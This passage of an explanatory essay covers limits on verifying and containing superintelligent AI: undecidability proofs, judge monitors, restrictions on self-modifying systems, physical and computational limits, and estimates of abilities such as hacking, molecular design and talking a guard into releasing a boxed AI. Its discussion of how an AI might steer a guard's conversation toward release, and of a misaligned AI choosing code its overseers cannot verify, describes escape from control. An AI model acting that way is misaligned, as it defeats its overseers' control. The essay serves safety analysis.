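4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

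To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to run any program that takes the state of the world as input. They conclude that nobody can guarantee strict containment in general. At best, people would have to accept a chance of error that could be very small but not zero.

The proof has little to do with intelligence. The harmful program in step 2 could be a few lines long, and the same theorem covers ordinary software, which engineers check every day. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, developers only need to check the program they want to run, not every possible program.

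A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss one such problem, that of identifying busy beavers, which are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all, and when the paper appeared, the case of machines with five states was still open because about 40 candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a computer-checked proof.

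A checker can also answer "don't know". If it approves only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, it never approves a harmful one, which is consistent with the theorem. But it will also reject some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think this drawback would be too great, because existing verification methods work only for restricted programs, and people want a superintelligence to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but it is a claim about usefulness, not a mathematical result.

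### Systems that people can check

CSER also replied that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Today's AI agents make this harder because they routinely write and run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that a language model inherits the halting problem from its tools. Their example is an agent that asks a computer to run one program and, if it returns an answer, asks the computer to run a dangerous one. If the first program can be anything, no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will make the second request.

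The question becomes decidable when memory and running time are limited, but Franco and Gershenson prove that it is then PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. They also show that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They propose building AIs from parts with proven properties and ensuring that every run ends. A neural network with a fixed input size always finishes, so in principle somebody could test every input. In practice, there are too many to test. A message of just 40 characters, at eight bits each, has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

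Melo and colleagues' less demanding option is a judge, a second program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the judge's check, but somebody still has to write a judge that can recognise harm. The guarantee can fail when the model is called repeatedly in a loop, as agents do, so they would cap the number of steps.

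Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a check on one fixed system may not survive the system's next change to itself. He accepts that people can, in principle, check a single finite system, but proves that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether safety will survive self-modification. He then describes what various restrictions would cost:

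| Restriction | What the developers give up |
|---|---|
| A simple monitor allows only actions it can assess | Actions too complex for the monitor to describe |
| The AI must prove each action safe before taking it | Safe actions whose proofs are too long |
| The AI plans only a few steps ahead | Long-term strategy |
| The AI stops after each self-modification for a new check | Speed and continuous operation |

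The last of these is much like Yudkowsky's pause on new capabilities. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but not a proof that one particular system, which keeps updating its knowledge of chemistry, never alters the code for its off switch. He therefore goes too far in concluding that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

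### Is the worst case the right one?

Even when checking is possible, it may take too long. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of a highly capable AI is intractable because it is like checking whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its m variables. One counterexample proves the formula is not always true, but confirming that there are none may mean trying all 2ᵐ settings, since no known method is fast for every formula.

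Computer scientists often dismiss worst-case results like this. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is slow in the worst case, but people use it because it is fast on average. Yao replies that a powerful AI searches for edge cases rather than meeting situations at random, gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable, and may behave well in tests but badly afterwards. A single failure could also be catastrophic.

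This is a good argument against trusting average test results, because of the adversarial selection described in the previous section. But it treats two different kinds of worst case as the same. One is the worst input to a given AI, which a hostile search might well find. The other is the AI that is hardest to verify, which is the kind Yao's theorem is about. Looking for edge cases does not in itself make an AI hard to verify, and its developers can choose a design that is easier to check.

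Yao's conclusion also doesn't follow from the numbers in the proof. The proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, yet Yao applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, and then there are at most about 540 million settings, which an ordinary computer can try one by one. The theorem does not cover that tolerance for more complex systems. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion. Such testing is possible, though it would take a lot of resources and reveal little about inputs that an adversary picks.

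Yao also argues that safe policies have "measure zero", so a random draw would essentially never produce one. But in Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, about 186 (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold. In the proof extending the claim to non-zero error tolerances, Yao also reverses a step by treating the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one.

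Another of Yao's proofs relies on a hidden backdoor that supposedly makes an AI very hard to verify. But this backdoor causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about one time in a million. A backdoor triggered only by a single secret input would be much harder to find.

Yao's defence works better for an AI that writes its own successor. If the first AI is misaligned, it might deliberately choose code that people can't verify, so the hardest system to check would be a realistic case. Developers could still refuse to run any successor that came without a proof they could check, though they would then reject some safe ones.

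## Showing that an ability is impossible

An analyst who assumes that a superintelligence has every ability nobody has shown to be impossible needs to know which abilities people can rule out. An argument that rules one out has to cover every possible system, including systems far more capable than the person making the argument. It isn't enough that nobody knows how to do the thing, or that today's models fail at it in tests.

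A few arguments do show that an ability is impossible. Genewein and colleagues list limits that come from physics, the time experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, and the mathematics of computation and logic. But they add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. The main reason is that a limit usually rules out one way of doing something, whereas the analyst wants to know whether any way exists.

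### Physical limits

Nothing carries information faster than light. A signal that follows the Earth's surface needs at least 57 milliseconds to get from London to Sydney, so two copies of an AI in those cities can't react to each other any sooner, though that is still less time than a person takes to blink.

Computing also takes energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. Suppose an AI tries to decrypt a message by testing every 256-bit key, and erases only one bit per key. It would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than it could get by converting a billion suns entirely into energy. For a 128-bit key, the minimum is about 10¹⁸ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in 31 years. Real computers use far more than the minimum, but physics alone doesn't rule out the shorter search.

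Even for the longer key, the calculation covers only an AI that erases bits at room temperature and tries the keys one by one. A flaw in the cipher might let it skip nearly all the keys, and tricking someone into handing over the right one would take almost no energy.

Some physical limits are too high to be much use for safety. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of computer, more than 10³⁰ times the rate of current chips.

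The time it takes to grow, build or test things is a more useful limit, because an AI can't speed up an experiment by thinking faster unless it can simulate the result. Baker's yeast doubles about every 90 minutes at best, so growing a trillion cells from a single cell takes at least two and a half days, however clever the grower is. A grower could avoid most of that wait by starting with a packet of yeast, which already contains billions of cells.

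### Computational limits

No program can solve the halting problem for every input, which is why no checker can vet every possible AI. Such impossibility proofs apply to a superintelligence as much as to a human programmer. But an AI trying to break into one server needs only one flaw in that server's software, not a procedure for finding the flaws in every possible program.

A computer could solve other problems by brute force, but it would take far too long. Most of the claimed limits on solving such problems are conjectures. The central one is that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that many problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Most researchers believe it, but nobody has proved it. Michael Sipser, who spent years on the question in the 1980s, says in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that there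 is "no road map" to a proof.

Even a proof of impossibility would only apply to the worst case. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, so a fast method that worked for every amino acid chain in those models would show that P equals NP. AlphaFold still predicts the shapes of many natural proteins very well, because it doesn't have to handle every possible chain.

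Encryption needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find, not just some keys. Nobody knows how to derive this stronger kind of hardness from P not equalling NP, so an analyst who relies on a cipher is relying on a further conjecture about that cipher.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a famous hardness conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT in October 2026. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position, on or off, for up to three switches, and at least one of them has to be in its named position. A rule might require, for example, that switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ settings to try.

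Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero, as though a computer had to try every setting of a fixed fraction of the variables. Hundreds of studies used the hypothesis to argue that other problems had no fast solution. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, and says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

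The new algorithms run in about 2^(n/f(n)) time, where f(n) grows roughly like √(log n) / log log n. Since f(n) eventually exceeds any fixed number, no fixed δ can work. Both companies published their proofs in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle that has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five settings obey both rules. The puzzle can't be split into separate parts because both rules use switch 2. The method therefore gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule as a number T goes from 0 to 1, which makes the count of valid settings 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two easy parts with 3 and 1 valid settings, and the count is 3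 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also calculates the slope there, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get the answer, 5. Values of T between 0 and 1 don't describe real puzzles, but the algorithm only needs the line through them.

None of this lets anyone solve a real puzzle faster. For puzzles with only a few rules per switch, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's proof guarantees no improvement on brute force until the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Anthropic's algorithm does better, and Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it further. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, the improved version would overtake the best known methods at about 2⁴²⁰ rules. That is about 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a broad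 class that includes Anthropic's can give any gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

So the failure of the conjecture gave nobody a new practical ability. Even while the conjecture seemed true, engineers had for years used software that solves many industrial 3-SAT puzzles with a million or more switches, because those puzzles are rarely the worst case.

Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the result might make around 50 of his papers irrelevant, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) are less gloomy in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT but allows the new algorithms. Many old results still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. For 1,000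 switches, the exponent n^0.99 is about 933 instead of 1,000.

Other results were precise enough for the difference to matter, so their proofs need a new assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, re-proves several of them from a separate conjecture about how hard it is to find groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

Someone who assumes the worst shouldn't treat an unproved conjecture as proof that anything is impossible, even after 27 years and hundreds of papers. Someone estimating probabilities can give it some weight, but should be careful about counting several conjectures as separate evidence. For example, Majdoddin points out that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, so is a related hypothesis about satisfying as many rules as possible.

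### Missing information and chaos

An AI can't learn what its data don't reveal. There are about eight billion people, so identifying one of them takes about 33 yes-or-no answers if everyone is equally likely at the start. An AI that has only 20 such answers about its guard can narrow the possibilities to about 7,600 people. To narrow them further, it would need more information, which it could get by asking the guard another question.

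The strongest example of a provably impossible ability is reading a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the key. The intercepted message is equally consistent with every possible text of the same length, so intelligence doesn't help. But people have to use the pad correctly, which includes never reusing a key. In 1942 a Soviet manufacturer printed thousands of pages of key twice, which eventually let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

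Even good data about the present may be of little use for predicting the future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos would severely limit some predictions made by a mind with unlimited thinking power that still had to obey the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and heat and quantum effects make some error unavoidable even with ideal instruments.

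Suppose the AI starts with an error of δ and can tolerate an error of Δ. If errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, and a second thousandfold improvement adds another 20. To extend the forecast by a year, the AI would have to make its initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller.

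Weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that detailed forecasts might therefore never reach beyond a few weeks, however good the measurements. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when guesses based on past climate records do better. They accept that an AI could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it will rain in July, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

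Even if an ability has a ceiling, people may be far below it. Google DeepMind's 2026 hurricane model is, on average, as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). If errors doubled every two days, a forecaster would have to cut the initial error by about 30 percent to gain that extra day. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers argued similarly that an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be far more capable than we are, though not omniscient.

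### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence could not always predict how somebody would respond. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson say it is unclear how much this affects the whole brain.

Several readers replied that an agent can often steer a system without predicting it far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table, without calculating where it will be in a minute. Similarly, people who ask an AI for a plan can ask for one that doesn't depend on unpredictable events.

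Steering a system can require far less precision than forecasting it. In the example above, forecasting a year further ahead required a measurement error 10⁵⁵ times smaller. An agent that corrects the system every two days only has to measure it to within half the tolerated error each time, if it can push hard enough to make the correction.

One reader went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", since a tiny push can grow into a large effect. Others pointed out that an agent can't choose the right push unless it can predict the result, and that the system will drift from the intended course once the agent loses contact with it. Opponents who can react more quickly may also cancel the push, even if they are much less intelligent.

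The guard's conversation with the AI fits the pinball example. The AI can read each reply before it writes the next message, so it doesn't have to know how the whole conversation will go. If the company allowed it one message and no reply, it would have to predict the guard's reaction. The chaos argument is therefore a better reason to restrict the feedback an AI receives than to trust a guard who talks to it for hours.

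This limit also protects people less from an AI that could achieve its goal through many different outcomes. It constrains an AI trying to make rain fall on one field on a given day next year, but an AI trying only to ruin the harvest can choose whichever method is easiest to control.

### Could a superintelligence cure ageing?

Suppose a cure for aging means a treatment that keeps people from becoming frailer as they get older. Energy limits don't rule this out, because a human body already runs and repairs itself on about 100 watts. Simulating every molecule in a body is far beyond any computer, but a cure may not require that, since doctors learned to cure many infections without it.

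Missing information is a more serious problem, since existing medical data may not reveal what causes ageing. The AI could ask for new experiments, but those take time. A trial that waits to see whether 60-year-olds live to 120 takes 60 years, whoever designs it. This wouldn't prevent an AI from inventing a cure sooner, and researchers might find signs that it works before the trial ends.

None of these limits shows that a cure is impossible, so someone who assumes the worst has to treat a superintelligence as able to find one. Someone estimating the probability of a cure has to get most of the evidence elsewhere, such as from the record of drug development. But the limits do support narrower claims, such as that nobody will complete a 30-year trial of a new drug within five years, so a plan that needs the results will have to wait for them.

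### When the argument might be wrong

Any argument that something is impossible may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the stated probability is very low. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but the argument has a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent if it were. The chance of a flawed argument then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the risk. The overall risk is about 10,000 times the report's estimate, and it would hardly change if the report had estimated zero. With these figures, nobody can be more than about 99.999 percent confident that the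 event won't happen.

The 0.1 percent figure is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of medical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. That argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake.

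That argument did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

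One objection is that a flaw might just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. But when the stated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out.

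For an AI, X is the event that the system has the ability. P(X | not A) could be much higher than 1 percent, because a superintelligence, unlike a collider, might look for mistakes in its own safety report. The table gives the lowest probability an analyst could reasonably assign to the ability, even if the argument concludes that it is impossible.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.1% chance of the ability if so | 1% chance | 50% chance |
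|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 20,000 |

Nuclear weapons research provides an example of an impossibility argument that held. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose heat faster than fusion could supply it, and the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere. When Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), they still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

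In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. The designers had treated lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, as almost inert, but it reacted and contributed much of the explosion's energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

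Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a mistake in the model, because they understood the physics but left out a reaction that mattered. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a mistaken theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

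Models of what a computer can do are also easy to get wrong. In 2014 Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University wrote software that let a computer with no radio send radio signals, which seems obviously impossible. The software made the computer's video cable act as an antenna, and a phone nearby picked up the data.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that any such black hole should evaporate. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and then the Earth would already have stopped, and survived, similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars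 that astronomers can still see.

If three independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The three arguments here share some physics, so the real chance is higher, but together they are still much more convincing than a single very small number. One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that.

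A proof checker such as Lean catches nearly all errors in calculation, but it doesn't catch omissions from the model of the system, such as a missing video cable.

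## Estimating how likely a specific ability is

For most of the abilities people worry about, nobody has shown that they are impossible, and nobody has seen an AI use them either. An estimator can work out a probability for each one in six steps:

1. Define the ability so that an observer could tell whether a system has it. "Superhuman persuasion" is too vague, but an experimenter could test whether a system gets a trained guard to open the door within two hours of text chat.
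2. Find a lower bound, meaning the hardest version of the task that a person or an existing AI has already managed, and note what resources they had.
3. Find an upper bound from physics, computation or missing information, if there is one.
4. Measure how fast AI systems are improving at the task, and extrapolate.
5. Ask several experts for their own probabilities before they hear one another's.
6. State a range, and say what evidence would change it.

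Writing down several versions of the ability, from easy to hard, helps because a harder version can't be more likely than an easier one. An analyst who gives the AI a 40 percent chance of persuading a guard within ten minutes can't give it a 30 percent chance of doing so within two hours.

Small uncertainties in a trend compound quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies suggesting that the algorithms behind language models become about three times as efficient each year, but the data are consistent with anything from two to six times. Over four years, a threefold annual gain would multiply efficiency by 81, but the possible range runs from 16 to nearly 1,300.

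Experts can also disagree so much that the result depends mainly on how their estimates are combined. If three experts say 1, 10 and 90 percent, the median is 10 percent, the mean is 34 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 18 percent. Reporting the disagreement is more honest than giving only one of these figures.

### What exceptional people can do

People are bad at guessing the lower bound. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous writer Expertium (2025) lists five humans who already do things that look like magic, in reply to someone who thought a superintelligence couldn't do anything very weird. Trevor Rainbolt has recognised Indonesia from a photo of blue sky. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail after 20 minutes in a helicopter, and Magnus Carlsen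 has played ten people at chess blindfolded. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering, using only a phone.

Readers disputed most of these examples. Adele Lopez pointed out that Rainbolt's video shows only his best guesses. Another reader said that strong chess players already hold positions in their heads, so playing blindfolded is less of an added difficulty than it seems. Lukas Finnveden noted that Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while associates brought in suitcases of cash for bribes, and that bank robbers surrounded by police often have good reasons to surrender. Cole Wyeth thought the examples showed only that people can become very good at one narrow thing with enough practice.

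Viliam defended the post, replying that one person with one extreme skill is already close to the limit of business as usual, and that an AI with all these skills, running as many copies as its resources allowed, would be completely different. Wyeth asked why anyone should expect an AI to have all the skills. Expertium answered that language models already have above-average knowledge of many fields at once.

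The critics are right about the examples, but the method still works if each lower bound includes the conditions under which somebody achieved it. Guzmán's case shows what a prisoner can do with money and a loyal organisation, which an isolated AI wouldn't have. Another reader suggested a better precedent for the guard. Sergey Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary, won over his prison guards and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. He had years to do it, so his case is weak evidence about a two-hour chat.

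### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Hacking has the highest lower bound of the three abilities considered here. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser in April 2026, without human help. A superintelligence could therefore almost certainly do the same.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version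 of Mythos and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several tests.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also given defenders up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl may have few flaws left, or the model may miss the same ones as earlier tools. A superintelligence would find far more flaws in the second case.

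A harder version of the ability is breaking into a chosen, well-defended system while its defenders are watching. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI later found that its GPT-5.6 models could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but could not complete an attack on hardened targets by themselves.

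That gap has since narrowed. OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5, so that test can no longer measure progress. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 percent. Epoch AI assumes that only about 65 percent of the software flaws included in that test are exploitable. If so, Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable ones.

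An attacker can exploit only flaws that exist, which sets an upper bound on hacking ability. Engineers have written a few small programs with computer-checked proofs that the code meets its specification. But ordinary company networks run many millions of lines of unproved code, and employees can be tricked, so this limit protects very few real systems.

### Changing people's minds

Several very large experiments have measured persuasion, mostly as a shift in opinion compared with a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the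 argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. On an immigration question, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words in a conversation.

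In the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive individual people were. None of their 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length.

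The trend in the 2025 experiments is a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. On that trend, a model trained with a million times as much would gain about 9.5 points, well short of mind control. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also mention theories that people have hard psychological limits to how far anyone can persuade them, which would flatten the trend at some unknown point.

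To be released, an AI would have to get its guard to act, so opinion change may be the wrong thing to measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions or give money. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Across models and prompts, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing. Giving people information was the most effective way to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a guard who half believes the AI deserves its freedom may be a bigger risk than a hostile one.

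People give up almost nothing by signing a petition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used decisions with real stakes in finance, health and public policy across three countries, which is closer to what an estimator needs. But its participants had no duty to refuse either.

### Building with molecules

The dispute about molecular engineering is older than language models. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost any stable structure by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that the machine's fingers would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the atoms react, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell,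 works without them. Smalley replied that ribosomes need water and so can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such machines might become.

The two men were partly arguing about different abilities. Ribosomes prove that molecular factories made of protein are possible in water, but not that dry machines could build diamond or steel. Yudkowsky's best-known scenario for a superintelligence needs both abilities. The AI orders proteins by email, somebody mixes them, and they assemble into a factory that builds tougher machines.

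Current AI can design proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is useful for making drugs but a long way from a factory. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes tests on five targets in November 2026. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes by reasoning and writing code, but a specialised model supplied the amino acid sequences and others helped choose which designs to make. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 percent) bound their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target had 18 binders, while another had only one. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher rates, though definitions of binding differ.

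UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the language models are partly reproducing their training data. OpenAI counters that, for one new shape, its model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

An AI does better when it can use specialised tools throughout. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Claude models a long instruction document, a computing budget and a list of targets, and let them choose everything else. Of the 1,320 proteins they designed, 354 (27 percent) bound to their targets, with at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. On one target from an earlier open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 from the competition. Early projects in this field had to screen tens of thousands of designs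 to find any binders.

Suppose a factory needs ten parts that work together, and each design works 11 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about one in four billion. If each design worked 99 percent of the time, the chance would be about 90 percent. But a designer who can test each part separately needs only about 90 attempts on average to get ten working parts, even at 11 percent. An estimate for this ability therefore depends heavily on whether the AI has a laboratory. It also depends on whether binding is a good guide to harder tasks, such as making parts that move or that build other parts, and the binding tests don't show whether it is.

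The ranges below are judgements, and somebody with the same evidence could reasonably dispute the wider ones.

| What a superintelligence might do | Probability that it could | Evidence that would change the range |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit an unknown flaw in a popular browser | Above 99% | Very little, since existing AI does this |
| Break into a chosen, well-defended company network within a week | 85–99% | Tests against defenders who are watching |
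| Persuade one trained guard in two hours of text | 30–95% | Experiments with people whose job is to refuse |
| Design proteins that bind most chosen targets | Above 99% | Very little |
| Design a protein factory, with repeated laboratory tests | 50–95% | Success or failure at designing moving parts |
| Design the same factory with no tests at all | 5–70% | How well AI predicts the behaviour of many parts together |

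### How forecasts have turned out

People have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores a year ahead. They expected about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model reached 50 percent. Forecasters guessed too low again in his contest for 2023, and AI experts guessed even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 percent.

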